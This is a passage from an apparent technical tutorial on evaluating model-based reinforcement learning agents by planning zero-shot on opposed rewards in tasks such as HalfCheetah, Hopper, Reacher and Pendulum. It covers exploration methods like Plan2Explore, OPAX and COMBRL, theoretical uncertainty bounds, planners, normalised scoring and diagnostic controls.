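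Iten and colleagues keep the bonus unchanged, which avoids this problem but makes the scores harder to interpret. Over a full episode, a hopper that stands still scores about 1,000, and one that drifts forward at 0.5 metres per second still scores about 500. Only the part of the score that comes from backward velocity measures the opposed behaviour. Version 5 of Gymnasium's Hopper returns the parts separately, so an experimenter can report the velocity part alone. That version also fixed a bug that gave the bonus on every step, even when the hopper was unhealthy.

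Another remedy, available in Hopper, is to switch off early termination so that every episode has the same length. The experimenter then has to check that the best policy isn't to fall over and slide backward. Episodes in HalfCheetah, Reacher, Pusher and Pendulum end only at the time limit, so their opposed rewards don't have the problem of early termination.

### Rewards with no ceiling

"Keep away" is a reasonable instruction for Reacher because its arm is fixed at one end and can't go far. A body that travels freely, such as Swimmer, can keep increasing its distance until the episode ends. If the reward at each step equals that distance and the body moves away at a steady speed, the return grows roughly with the square of the episode's length, so doubling the number of steps about quadruples the score even though the agent behaves the same way.

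Errors in the dynamics model also do more harm when the reward has no upper limit, because the planner will choose actions that the model wrongly predicts will send the body off at enormous speed. A cap limits how much the planner can gain from such an error. The experimenter could stop counting distance beyond a chosen radius, or reward speed away from the target and clamp it as Sekar and colleagues did for the cheetah.

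### Start states and unequal difficulty

The two pairs of pendulum tasks in the COMBRL experiments both oppose an upright goal to a downward one, but the pairs differ greatly in difficulty. Iten and colleagues start both tasks in a pair from the same position. The rod begins up for "balance upright" and "swing down", and down for "keep down" and "swing up".

Whether a task is trivial depends on the starting position and speed. An agent that does nothing solves "keep down" from a downward start, so a test that used it as the opposed task would be nearly worthless. Iten and colleagues use "keep down" only as a primary task. With Gymnasium's default random starting angles and speeds, the agent would have to act, because a frictionless pendulum keeps swinging until the motor brakes it.

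Swinging the rod down changes its energy by as much as swinging it up. By the pendulum's equation, full torque adds or removes that much energy over about five radians of travel. The agent can bring the rod down by pushing against its motion until it stops, but bringing it up requires timing pushes over several swings and then catching the rod at the top. There, gravity makes a small tilt from upright about 2.7 times larger every quarter of a second. A similar error at the bottom only leaves the rod swaying slightly, so a planner can bring the rod to rest there with a much less accurate model.

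The primary tasks also provide different experience. An agent learning to balance the rod drops it many times and so sees how it swings down, while an agent rewarded for keeping the rod down may hardly ever see the upper half of the circle. "Keep down, then swing up" should therefore be a much harder test than "balance upright, then swing down" for an agent that explores only to earn its primary reward. Iten and colleagues' settings are consistent with this, since COMBRL's tuned weight on exploration was 50 for the first pair and 10 for the second, though other factors may have influenced the tuning.

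MountainCar is lopsided too. The height of the track at position x is proportional to sin 3x. The goal is at 0.45 on the right, and the track ends at −1.2 on the left. Measured from the valley floor, the left end is only about 73 per cent as high as the goal. An agent trained to go right and tested on going left therefore has an easier climb in the test than in training.

### A checklist for a usable pair

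1. Split the primary reward into its terms and choose the sign of each one in the opposed reward. Effort penalties should normally remain penalties.
2. Reverse the aim before applying any clamp.
3. Use the same start states and episode length for both tasks. If episodes can end early, calculate what an agent earns by ending one immediately.
4. Calculate the opposed return for doing nothing, for applying full torque and for continuing the primary behaviour. The intended behaviour should beat all three by a wide margin.
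5. Put a ceiling on any reward for distance or speed.
6. Train a specialist, which is an agent that learns directly on the opposed reward, and watch what it does. If it whirls, flails or falls over, rewrite the formula.
7. Run the pair in both directions where possible, because one direction may be much easier.
8. Publish the full formula, the start states and the version of the environment.

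## Gathering the training experience

Even a carefully written opposed reward can only test what the model learned from its training data. The agent generates this data by acting, so its training reward also determines which movements the model learns about.

### Why reward-seeking data leave gaps

Early in training, a cheetah rewarded for forward speed twitches, falls over and occasionally slides backward. Once it finds a forward gait that works, it mostly repeats and refines it. If that happens after 50 of 1,000 episodes, about 95 per cent of the data shows forward running, and the rest shows a cheetah that can't yet run. The dataset may contain no sustained backward gait. Sukhija et al. and Iten et al. both call this a directional bias, in which the model becomes accurate where the reward is high but has little data to learn from elsewhere.

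A planner that only maximises reward won't correct the problem. If the model wrongly predicts that an untried movement is useless, the planner avoids it, and the agent never collects the data that would expose the error. This can even stop an agent from learning its primary task. In *SOMBRL*, Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a radio-controlled car a parking manoeuvre with a sparse reward. With a planner that gave no bonus for exploring, the car learned the manoeuvre in one of five attempts and ended up not moving in the other four.

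Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, describe a less obvious fault. If the training policy π always takes the same action in a given state, a dynamics model can fit the data perfectly while ignoring the action. It then learns an average over the policy's habits:

p^π(s′ | s) = ∫ p(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) da

Suppose a galloping cheetah always applies a torque of 0.8 at a certain point in its stride, and its speed then rises by 0.4 metres per second. One model might learn that the change in speed is half the torque, and another that the change is always 0.4. Both match every observation, but for a torque of −0.8, the first predicts that speed will fall by 0.4 and the second that it will rise by 0.4. A planner using the second model would find no way to slow down, let alone run backward.

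Nam and colleagues found signs of this fault in models trained on expert demonstrations. In their Push-T task, the agent pushes a block to a target, so an expert far from the block nearly always moves towards it. Models trained on these demonstrations did poorly on Avoid-T, where the agent only has to move around while keeping away from the block. When the experimenters held the state fixed and substituted other actions, the predictions changed least where the expert's behaviour was most constrained. This low sensitivity doesn't prove that the predictions are wrong. Expert demonstrations lack the clumsy early episodes in a reinforcement-learning agent's data, so the fault should be milder in a cheetah that learned by trial and error.

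Nam and colleagues also gave some models the true state instead of images. Under the new goals, these models' planning held up or improved on tasks that required only free movement. It got worse on tasks that required precise contact with objects, where prediction errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Free movement may be easier because each part of the state depends on only a few variables, which the model can recombine in new ways. During contact, the effect of a push can depend on the whole configuration. A cheetah moves by pushing against the ground, so running backward is probably one of the harder tasks.

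*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) provides a cleaner test of whether broader data helps. For each of two robot tasks, the researchers built two datasets, both containing the same 200 expert demonstrations plus 1,000 other episodes. Those other episodes came from an early version of the policy, whose behavior was more varied, in one dataset and from the final version in the other. The researchers trained the same type of model on each dataset, and the model with the more varied data had lower error on held-out episodes at every prediction length on both tasks. *Zero-shot World Models via Search in Memory* (2025) also found that broader coverage of the latent space correlated with lower prediction error, most strongly for PlaNet, whose latent dynamics model Plan2Explore also uses.

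### Plan2Explore: looking for disagreement

Random actions are a weak remedy, because a cheetah that moves at random rarely takes several coordinated strides in either direction. Another approach, rewarding the agent wherever its model has just made a large error, has two drawbacks. Some errors come from randomness in the environment (aleatoric uncertainty), which more data cannot remove, so the agent may keep returning to a source of noise. The agent also measures the error only after arriving, by which time the place is no longer new.

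Sekar and colleagues avoid both problems by estimating epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, before the agent acts. Alongside the world model, they train five small neural networks. Each takes the latent state and an action, and predicts the 1,024 numbers that the image encoder will produce for the next image. The networks start from different random weights and see the data in a different order, so they tend to agree on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones. The intrinsic reward is the variance of their predictions:

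D(s, a) = (1/(K − 1)) × Σₖ (μₖ(s, a) − μ̄(s, a))²

Here K is the number of networks, μₖ is the prediction of network k, and μ̄ is the average prediction. Suppose the networks predict changes in the cheetah's speed directly. For the familiar torque of 0.8, all five predict +0.4, so D = 0. For the unfamiliar torque of −0.8, they predict −0.4, −0.2, 0, +0.2 and +0.4. The squared differences from the average add up to 0.40, and dividing by 4 gives D = 0.10. The agent therefore gets a larger bonus for trying the unfamiliar torque. After enough attempts, the predictions converge and the bonus disappears. This happens even if the outcome is noisy, because the networks all learn to predict the average outcome.

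The exploration phase repeats a short loop:

1. Collect a few episodes of random behaviour.
2. Train the world model and the five networks on all the data so far.
3. Train an exploration policy inside the world model to maximise the sum of future disagreement.
4. Run that policy in the environment, add the new episodes to the data, and return to step 2.

Because step 3 takes place inside the model, the policy can learn to pass through familiar states to reach new ones many steps later. A cheetah could learn to brake, for example, because braking leads to backward motion that the networks can't yet predict.

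Sekar and colleagues justify the disagreement reward with information theory. The information that the next observation gives about the model's parameters equals the total uncertainty about that observation minus the part due to noise. Their networks assume a fixed amount of noise, so the agent only has to maximise the total uncertainty. This has no convenient formula, but it grows as the networks' predictions spread apart, so they use the variance of the predictions instead. The argument makes disagreement a reasonable approximation to information gain, but it doesn't prove that the model eventually becomes accurate everywhere.

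### OPAX: planning optimistically for information

Sukhija and colleagues start from the same quantity, the information that a trajectory would provide about the true dynamics. They prove that it is at most half of the following sum, which their agent maximises in each episode:

Σₜ Σⱼ log(1 + σⱼ²(xₜ, uₜ)/σ²)

Here xₜ and uₜ are the state and action at step t, σⱼ is the model's epistemic uncertainty about the j-th part of the next state, and σ² is the variance of the environment's noise. The logarithm limits how much any single prediction can contribute. The term is log 2, or about 0.69, when the epistemic variance equals the noise variance, and about 4.62 when it is a hundred times the noise variance. That is less than a sevenfold increase, whereas Plan2Explore's variance reward would increase a hundredfold. OPAX should therefore be less likely than Plan2Explore to spend a whole episode on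 one very uncertain part of the state.

Planning such a trajectory requires a dynamics model, which is exactly what the agent doesn't yet have. Many earlier methods plan with the model's average prediction μ. If μ wrongly implies that the cheetah always falls when it steps backward, the planner has no route to whatever lies beyond that step. Sukhija and colleagues instead let the planner choose any outcome that the model considers plausible:

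x̂ₜ₊₁ = μ(x̂ₜ, uₜ) + β σ(x̂ₜ, uₜ) η(x̂ₜ) + noise

The hat marks an imagined state, β sets the width of the plausible range, and η is a second policy whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the model predicts that a push will change the cheetah's speed by −0.1, with an uncertainty of 0.3, and that β = 2. The planner can then use any change from −0.7 to +0.5, and it picks the one that leads to the most information later. If the actual change is different, the attempt still produces data about a movement the model could not yet predict well.

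The disadvantage is that planning takes more computation, because the planner has to choose an η for every dimension of the state as well as the ordinary action. In a robot-arm environment that Sukhija and colleagues used, with 58 state dimensions and 4 action dimensions, the planner searches over 62 numbers at each step instead of 4.

### COMBRL and SOMBRL: one weight for reward and uncertainty

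Plan2Explore and OPAX ignore task rewards while they explore. COMBRL can pursue a primary reward at the same time. Its model predicts how fast the state is changing rather than the state at the next step, and in each episode its policy maximises:

∫₀ᵀ (r + λ‖σ‖)/(1 + λ) dt

T is the length of the episode, r is the primary reward, and ‖σ‖ is the overall size of the model's uncertainty. The weight λ sets how much uncertainty counts relative to reward. Dividing by 1 + λ turns the sum into a weighted average, which keeps it finite as λ grows and doesn't affect which trajectory is best for a given λ.

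Suppose the planner compares two trajectories. A forward gallop has a total reward of 10 and a total uncertainty of 1. An attempt to run backward has a reward of −2 and an uncertainty of 4.

| λ | Score for galloping forward | Score for trying to run backward | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −2 | Forward |
| 1 | 5.5 | 1 | Forward |
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | Tie |
| 9 | 1.9 | 3.4 | Backward |
| Infinite | 1 | 4 | Backward |

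The ranking changes at λ = 4, which is the difference in reward, 12, divided by the difference in uncertainty, 3. At λ = 0, the agent is greedy, and its model improves only through the data that reward-seeking happens to produce. At intermediate values, the agent gives up some reward to try movements that it can't yet predict. As λ approaches infinity, COMBRL becomes a pure explorer like Plan2Explore or OPAX. The "primary" reward then has no influence on the data, so the opposed reward no longer reverses anything the agent was trained to do.

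Exploration also declines when λ stays the same. If a few backward attempts reduce the uncertainty of the second trajectory from 4 to 2, that trajectory outranks the first only when λ is above 12. An agent with λ = 9 then returns to galloping forward, even though it may still have too little experience to run backward well.

Iten and colleagues describe three ways to set the weight. A static λ stays the same throughout training, and they used one for Hopper, Reacher and Pusher in their opposed-reward tests. An annealed λ falls steadily, with λₙ = λ₀(1 − n/N) in episode n of N, and they used one for MountainCar, HalfCheetah and both Pendulum pairs. If the weight in the example starts at 9 and the uncertainties stay fixed, it drops below 4 after five-ninths of the episodes, and the agent stops choosing to run backward. The earlier backward data stays in the dataset, so annealing does not necessarily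 erase what the model has learned.

The third option adjusts λ automatically by minimising:

L(λ) = E[log λ × (σ(x, u) − σ(x, ū))]

Here u is an action from the current policy, and ū is an action from a slowly updated copy of it. If the current policy chooses less uncertain actions than the copy, the bracket is negative and minimising the loss increases λ. If the current policy chooses more uncertain actions, λ falls. When Iten and colleagues used this method to study learning on primary tasks, λ usually decreased during training.

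The right value of λ depends on the units of the reward and the state. Multiplying every reward by 10 requires a λ ten times as large to produce the same behaviour. The tuned weights in the opposed-reward tests range from 0.17 for Reacher to 50 for MountainCar, but the MountainCar agent did not necessarily explore about 300 times as much.

SOMBRL uses the same combination of reward and uncertainty in discrete time, without the division by 1 + λ. Both methods normally plan with the average model, so they don't need OPAX's extra η variables. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues explain why this can still count as optimistic planning. The model may predict the wrong return for a policy, but under their assumptions the error is at most proportional to the uncertainty along the policy's trajectory. Adding a large enough multiple of that uncertainty to the predicted return therefore gives a value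 that is, with high probability, at least as high as the true return. Planning with the average model is also faster. On a pendulum task, COMBRL trained in about 11 minutes, while an earlier method that searched over plausible dynamics took 31.

Both papers prove that cumulative regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over all episodes, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall on the primary reward approaches zero. This guarantee is of little use for an opposed reward, because an agent can achieve low regret by learning to run forward perfectly without ever learning to run backward.

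### What the uncertainty bounds guarantee

The theorems about pure exploration are more relevant, because they limit the uncertainty that any policy could encounter, including one that runs backward. They rely on several assumptions:

- **Smoothness.** The dynamics and policies are Lipschitz continuous, which means that a small change in the input can change the output by at most a fixed multiple L. COMBRL also assumes this of the reward.
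- **Well-behaved noise.** Large disturbances are about as rare as in a normal distribution, or rarer.
- **Calibration.** With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's error |μ(z) − f(z)| is at most βσ(z) for every state-action pair z and after every episode, where f is the true dynamics.

For COMBRL with infinite λ, Theorem 2 of Iten and colleagues also requires that more data never increases the model's uncertainty at any point. It then states that after N episodes:

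max over π of ∫₀ᵀ ‖σ(x(t), π(x(t)))‖ dt ≤ O(√(I_N³/N))

The left side is the total uncertainty along the worst trajectory that any allowed policy could produce. I_N, the model complexity, measures how much total uncertainty the agent could encounter over N episodes, and is larger for dynamics that are harder to learn. If I_N stayed constant, four times as many episodes would halve the bound. In practice I_N grows, so the bound approaches zero only if I_N³ grows more slowly than N.

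Sukhija and colleagues prove a similar result for OPAX when the model is a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that gives a prediction and an error bar for every input, using a function called a kernel to determine how much one input reveals about another. With Gaussian noise, the result is:

max over π of E[max over z on the trajectory of ½ Σⱼ σⱼ²(z)] ≤ O(β_N T^(3/2) √(γ_N/N))

Here γ_N is the most information that N episodes could provide under the chosen kernel. For common smooth kernels, it grows only as a power of log N. In that case, the uncertainty at every reachable state-action pair converges to zero with probability 1. A pair is reachable if some allowed policy can get there within T steps, so the result covers backward running if the cheetah can physically do it and the policy class includes it.

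A lemma in the COMBRL paper bounds the error in a policy's predicted return by a constant times the model's uncertainty along the policy's trajectory. The constant depends on the reward only through its Lipschitz constant, which is the same for the primary reward r and its negation −r. A model with low uncertainty everywhere therefore has the same low bound on this error under both rewards.

However, the constant can be enormous because it includes the factor e^(L(1 + L_π)T), where L_π is the Lipschitz constant of the policy. If L(1 + L_π) is 1 per second, this factor is about 22,000 for a ten-second episode. A cheetah's L is likely to be much larger than 1 per second, because a foot's speed changes almost instantly when it hits the ground. Some rewards also violate the smoothness assumption, such as the MountainCar reward, which jumps by 100 at the goal.

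Gaussian processes satisfy the calibration assumption when the true dynamics belong to the space of functions defined by the kernel and have a bounded norm in that space. With a fixed kernel, their uncertainty also never increases as data arrives. Neural ensembles, which Iten and colleagues used for the opposed-reward tests, are not guaranteed to have either property. Retraining can increase the networks' disagreement at some points. A more serious problem is that all five networks can agree on a wrong prediction. If every network learned that the cheetah gains 0.4 metres per second whatever the torque, σ would be zero at a torque of −0.8, and no finite β could make βσ as large as the error. The agent would also receive no bonus for testing that torque. The networks might well all learn such a shortcut, since they train on the same narrow data.

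Researchers can recalibrate an ensemble by comparing its error bars with its actual errors, but only on data they have. Sukhija and colleagues prove a version of their result for any calibrated model, which could in principle include an ensemble. That version guarantees convergence only if the model complexity grows slowly enough, and they say that finding a worst-case bound on this complexity is an open problem.

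The theory and the experiments differ in other ways too. In the COMBRL proof, λ grows with the number of episodes, whereas the annealed schedule reduces it to zero. Iten and colleagues explain that the continuous-time guarantee needs more measurements in each successive episode, but they measure at a fixed rate in their opposed-reward tests. The theorems are a good reason to explore where the model is uncertain, but they don't guarantee the accuracy of any particular neural model of a cheetah.

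### Coverage for more than one task

*World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) explains mathematically why exploration helps across tasks. It compares a planner that chooses its own exploration with an imitator that copies expert actions, on tasks with the same dynamics but different rewards. Every transition the planner observes helps it with every task, whereas an expert's action helps the imitator only with the task the expert was performing. For finite numbers of states and actions and known rewards, the planner's shortfall on each task shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K episodes, regardless of the number of tasks. In the worst case, the imitator's average shortfall grows with the number of tasks until it reaches a ceiling.

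In this proof, the planner's advantage appears only when the number of tasks exceeds roughly H⁴|S||A|/ε, where H is the number of steps, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and ε is the acceptable shortfall. With 10 steps, 10 states, 2 actions and ε = 0.1, that is about two million tasks, so the proof doesn't show that planning wins on a single pair of opposed tasks. The comparison also favors the imitator more than an opposed-reward test would, because the imitator receives demonstrations of all the tasks.

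A second theorem by Zhang, Huang and Du is closer to the cheetah's problem. It describes each state-action pair by a list of features and assumes that the transition probabilities are linear in them. The planner's shortfall is proportional to 1/(κ√K), where K is the number of episodes and κ measures how well the best exploration policy can cover the least-covered direction in feature space. If κ halves, the agent needs four times as many episodes for the same guarantee. Even the best explorer needs a lot of data if some kinds of movement are hard to produce, and an agent that only runs forward may cover those movements far less well.

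Intrinsic rewards other than disagreement can also produce broad coverage. Keller and colleagues compared 24 intrinsic rewards, using agents in which each reward could affect the world model only through the data it collected. Methods based on prediction error or model uncertainty were the strongest group overall. Within that group, ensemble disagreement had an average gain of 19.8 per cent across nine settings, compared with 17.7 per cent for simple prediction error and 10.7 per cent for a more elaborate measure of information gain. The best method also varied with the environment. In Craftax, a game in which an agent gathers resources and makes tools, Never Give Up performed best. It rewards states that are new both within the episode and over the agent's lifetime.

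Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, question whether exploration should always target uncertainty in the dynamics model. Their agent learns value functions for many possible rewards instead of planning in a model, so it explores where those value functions are uncertain. It learned good policies from less data than agents whose exploration was independent of what they were learning. Experimenters who plan to carry over a dynamics model have good reason to explore where that model is uncertain, but an agent that will rely on value functions may need different data.

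## Running and scoring the test

An agent may score poorly on the opposed reward because its planner is too weak to use a good model, or score well because almost any behaviour earns that reward. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter needs a fixed procedure and several reference scores.

### The procedure

1. Train the agent on the primary reward and store every state and action.
2. Save a snapshot of the model and the data at regular intervals.
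3. Freeze the dynamics model in each snapshot, and keep test episodes out of its training data.
4. Give the planner the opposed reward.
5. Plan inside the frozen model, or train a new policy there.
6. Run the result in the real environment from fresh start states, without exploration noise.
7. Record the return of each episode, the return the planner predicted, and a direct measure of the behaviour, such as average backward speed.

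Sekar and colleagues train a new policy at each snapshot. The zero-shot scores in their table are averages over the last 20 episodes before 3.5 million environment steps. Their algorithm has an optional step that adds the test episode to the dataset and repeats the process. They omit this step because it would make the test few-shot rather than zero-shot.

Snapshots matter because a single final score would not show that a model improved at first and then got worse as forward running came to make up most of its data.

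A planner that replans at every step receives the real state throughout the test episode. This doesn't break the zero-shot rule as long as the model stays fixed, since an ordinary policy receives the state too. However, each observation corrects the model's drift, so frequent replanning can hide prediction errors. Replanning less often can expose them.

### Two planners

Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains an actor, which is a policy, and a critic, which estimates that policy's Q-function. It maximises:

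E[Σₜ γ^t (rₜ + α H(π(·|sₜ)))]

Here H is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, and α sets how much that randomness counts. To plan with SAC, Sukhija and colleagues draw states from the stored data, simulate a few steps from each one in the learned model, and update the actor and critic on the simulated transitions. They simulate 4 steps from each of 500 states for MountainCar, and 10 steps from each of 2,000 states for Reacher. Short simulations limit the build-up of error, and the critic estimates the reward after the simulation ends.

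The cross-entropy method is a version of model predictive control that narrows its search in rounds. Before each real action, the planner:

1. samples many action sequences from a normal distribution;
2. predicts the return of each sequence in the model;
3. keeps the best ones, called elites;
4. refits the distribution to the elites and samples again.

For the cheetah, Sukhija and colleagues sample 200 sequences of 10 actions, keep 20 elites and run 5 rounds. Each action lasts four simulator steps, so each plan covers 40 steps.

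They use iCEM, a version of the cross-entropy method that Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning*. Independent random torques tend to cancel out, so the cheetah mostly twitches. iCEM samples smoother sequences, in which the power at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^β. At β = 0 the actions are independent, and a larger β produces longer pushes in one direction. iCEM also reuses some elites in later rounds and at the next time step, and samples fewer sequences as the search narrows. It needed 2.7 to 22 times fewer samples than the earlier method.

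A published test should list the planner's settings, because planners with the same name can differ. Sukhija and colleagues set β to 0.25, while *Bilinear World Models* (2026) uses 2 and does not carry the previous plan over to the next time step.

iCEM suits rewards that arrive quickly, such as running speed, and it can switch to a new reward without any training. It struggles when the reward is far away. If a car in the valley can't reach the goal within the planning horizon, every sequence earns nothing except an effort penalty, so the best plan is to stay put. For this reason, Sukhija and colleagues use SAC for MountainCar and Reacher, where they reward only reaching the goal, and iCEM for their other Gym and Control Suite tasks. A longer horizon is an alternative, though it gives prediction errors more time to grow. Iten and colleagues made iCEM look 100 steps ahead in one set of MountainCar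 experiments, but used SAC for their opposed-reward tests.

A strong planner can also find unintended solutions. Pinneri and colleagues had to penalise large body angles in HalfCheetah because good optimisers often make the cheetah roll. A planner searching for backward speed could presumably make it roll backward.

### The extra error from a learned reward

Plan2Explore's reward predictor can add errors that OPAX and COMBRL avoid by using the reward formula itself.

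*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) separates two sources of error in a predicted return. The reward predictor makes its own mistakes, and it also receives imagined states that have drifted from the true ones. Suppose the predictor is wrong by at most ε per step, each model step adds a state error of at most e, and a unit of state error changes the predicted reward by at most L. If the state errors simply add up, the error in the return over H steps is at most:

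Hε + L e H(H + 1)/2

With ε and Le both equal to 0.01, the bound is 0.10 + 0.55 for 10 steps and 0.20 + 2.10 for 20 steps. Doubling the horizon doubles the first term, which comes from the predictor, and nearly quadruples the second, which comes from drift.

The reward predictor can still be the main problem. *DreamSmooth* (2023) describes a DreamerV3 agent working through a series of tasks in RoboDesk, a simulated desk. Its reward model did not reliably detect completion of the second task, and the policy learned the first task but did not get past it. Before an opposed-reward test, the experimenter should check the new predictor on held-out states, including some with high opposed reward.

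### Reference scores

| Reference | How to obtain it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Draw every action at random from the allowed range | The return available without learning |
| No action | Apply zero force throughout | The return from the start position and passive physics |
| Frozen policy | Rescore saved episodes of the primary policy | The return from continuing the old behaviour |
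| Specialist | Train the same algorithm on the opposed reward for the same number of environment steps | The return from direct training |
| Same planner with the true dynamics | Let the planner search in the simulator itself | The return this planner can get from a perfect model |

The last reference is the planner's score with the true dynamics, which keeps the experimenter from blaming the model for the planner's limits. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) tuned a planner on the true dynamics and then kept its settings fixed for every learned model. On a two-legged walker's running task, where the maximum score is 1,000, the planner averaged 590 with the true dynamics, 465 with a model trained on running data and 395 with a model trained on standing data. Most of the gap between 395 and 1,000 therefore remains even with a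 perfect model.

### The normalised score

Raw returns have different scales and starting points, so the experimenter can place them between two references:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (specialist − random)

A score of 0 matches random actions and a score of 1 matches the specialist. The numbers below are invented:

| Opposed task | Random | Simple behaviour | Agent | Specialist | Normalised score |
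|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run backward | 2 | 0 (lying still) | 242 | 302 | 240/300 = 0.80 |
| Reacher, keep away | 850 | 860 (motionless arm) | 865 | 950 | 15/100 = 0.15 |
| Hopper, hop backward | 20 | 1,000 (standing still) | 1,040 | 3,020 | 1,020/3,000 = 0.34 |

The Reacher agent has a much higher raw return than the cheetah and reaches 91 per cent of the specialist's return, but its normalised score is only 0.15 because random movement already keeps the fingertip away from the target most of the time. A hopper that stood still would score 980/3,000, or 0.33, so almost all of the hopper agent's 0.34 could come from the bonus for healthy posture. The experimenter should therefore normalise every reference score as well as the agent's.

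Published results show the same effect on ordinary tasks. On the Control Suite task of making a walker stand, Plan2Explore scored 331, about half of the 656 that Dreamer scored after training on the task. An agent that explored at random and then trained a policy in its model scored 302. With that agent as the lower reference, Plan2Explore's normalised score is 29/354, or 0.08. This score measures the benefit of better exploration and is not interchangeable with one that uses random actions at test time as the lower reference.

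Multiplying the reward by a positive number leaves the normalised score unchanged, and so does adding a constant to the reward at every step if all episodes have the same length. The score can exceed 1 because the specialist may not be optimal. On hopping, for example, Plan2Explore scored 433, while the task-trained Dreamer scored 337. If the specialist barely beats random actions, the denominator is close to zero and the score is meaningless.

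### Locating a failure

The experimenter can replace parts of the system with perfect or stronger versions and see which replacement restores the return. In this invented example, two cheetahs fail equally badly at running backward, and the specialist scores 300:

| Version tested | Cheetah A | Cheetah B |
|---|---|---|
| Learned dynamics, original planner | 60 | 60 |
| True dynamics, original planner | 270 | 75 |
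| Learned dynamics, stronger planner | 65 | 240 |
| True dynamics, stronger planner | 290 | 290 |

Cheetah A has a poor model, while Cheetah B has a usable model but a planner that can't exploit it. If replacing the model and the planner helps only when both are replaced together, both are at fault. For an agent with a reward predictor, the experimenter should first replace only the dynamics, by feeding the predictor real images from the simulator, and then replace the predictor with the true reward.

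Min, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar replacement in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*. For each start, they compared the model's ranking of 300 candidate action sequences with a ranking by how close each sequence physically came to the goal. On Reacher, the rank correlation for one model was 0.46 when it scored predicted outcomes and 0.98 when it scored real ones, so prediction was the weak part. On a block-moving task, the correlation stayed near zero even with real outcomes, so the problem was how the model measured distance to the goal, and better dynamics would not have helped.

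A stronger planner doesn't always improve the real return, because it is also better at exploiting the model's errors. Lutter and colleagues found that plans made in learned models often had a higher predicted reward than the agent obtained. In one case the planned actions made a humanoid float in mid-air. A large gap between the predicted and obtained return is therefore evidence of an error in the model or the reward predictor.

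Replacing the dynamics can give misleading results when the planner is SAC. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that when methods that train on short simulations from stored states were given the true dynamics, their performance collapsed in most environments. Some states appeared only at the end of a simulation, so the critic used their values as targets but never corrected them. The actor then learned to reach whichever of these states the critic overrated. The methods' usual penalties for model uncertainty had hidden this problem, but they disappear when the model is perfect.

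The SAC planner of Sukhija and colleagues also starts short simulations from stored states. A forward-trained agent's simulations may be less likely than an explorer's to reach fast backward running, so the agent could fail even with perfect dynamics. The experimenter can avoid this in the diagnostic run by training SAC on full episodes in the true simulator.

### Measuring error where the opposed task needs accuracy

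The specialist's trajectories show which states and actions matter for the opposed task. The experimenter can start the model at states along those trajectories, give it the specialist's actions, and compare its predictions with what happened. The same comparison on the primary policy's trajectories provides a baseline.

A model's average error over all state variables does not show whether it is accurate on the variables that the planner needs. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, added controlled errors to models of a small gridworld. Two models differed by 1 per cent in total error, but the planner reached the goal in 97 per cent of episodes with one and 37 per cent with the other, because only the second had errors in variables that the planner needed. Changing the task could reverse the ranking of models. A test of backward running should therefore report the model's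 error separately for backward speed and for each joint and contact variable that determines it.

Accuracy on the specialist's own actions isn't enough either, since a planner must compare them with alternatives. A model that overestimates backward speed by 1 metre per second for every action sequence still ranks the sequences correctly by speed, but a smaller error that reverses the order of two sequences can change the decision. In 6 of 16 combinations of model and task, Min and colleagues improved the choice of actions more by correcting the predicted differences between candidates than by correcting the error they shared, even though the first correction left more total squared error. The experimenter should therefore also try altered versions of the specialist's actions from the same states.

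The specialist's actions can also show that the planner's search failed. If the model predicts a higher return for the specialist's actions than for the planner's over the same horizon, the search missed a plan that was better under the model.

### Controls

The simplest control is to treat the primary reward as if it were new and rerun the whole procedure. If a forward-trained cheetah can't run forward this way, the planner, the reward predictor or the code is faulty, and the cheetah's score for running backward is uninformative.

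Testing each pair of tasks in both directions separates the difficulty of a task from the effect of training on its opposite. Transfer often differs by direction even between tasks that are not opposites. In the walker experiments of Lutter and colleagues, a model trained on standing data scored 15 per cent lower at running than a model trained on running data. In the other direction, the loss was only 4 per cent. Running data includes upright postures as well as the fast strides that standing data lacks.

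The agent can also be compared on an unrelated new task, such as Sekar and colleagues' flipping tasks for the cheetah. If its normalised scores are equally low on flipping and backward running, it probably struggles with new tasks in general. Poor performance on backward running alone suggests a problem specific to the reversal.

### Seeds, intervals and selection bias

Each full training run, with its own random seed and its own exploration, counts as one data point. A hundred test episodes from one run measure that run precisely, but they don't show how much another run would differ.

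Sekar and colleagues used three seeds and plotted standard deviations. Sukhija and colleagues used ten seeds for their main tasks and plotted two standard errors, while Iten and colleagues used five or ten and plotted one standard error, so the bands are not comparable. If returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 60, the standard error is 60/√n, or about 35 for three runs and 19 for ten. A 95 per cent interval based on the t-distribution is then about ±149 for three runs and ±43 for ten, so with three runs only a very large difference between agents is convincing.

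The reference scores used for normalisation are uncertain too. The experimenter can estimate the combined uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing training runs with replacement for the agent and the references, and recalculating the normalised score each time.

Choosing the best snapshot inflates the result. If 20 snapshots each have a true average return of 200, and their measured returns vary independently with a standard deviation of 30, the highest measurement will average about 256. Sukhija and colleagues report the best performance across all episodes, which can introduce this bias and tends to favour methods with noisier scores. Selecting a snapshot by its opposed return also uses feedback from the real environment that a zero-shot agent is not supposed to have. The final snapshot is safer, provided the experimenter commits to it beforehand.

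Tuning an agent on the opposed return also makes its opposed scores too favourable. Iten and colleagues list an optimised exploration weight for each task pair, and if they chose it using the opposed return, their tuned agent's opposed scores have this problem. Their purely exploratory agent has no such weight to tune. To avoid this, experimenters can choose settings on the primary task or on a separate set of tasks, then run the opposed test once with new seeds.

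## Results on Gym and DeepMind Control tasks

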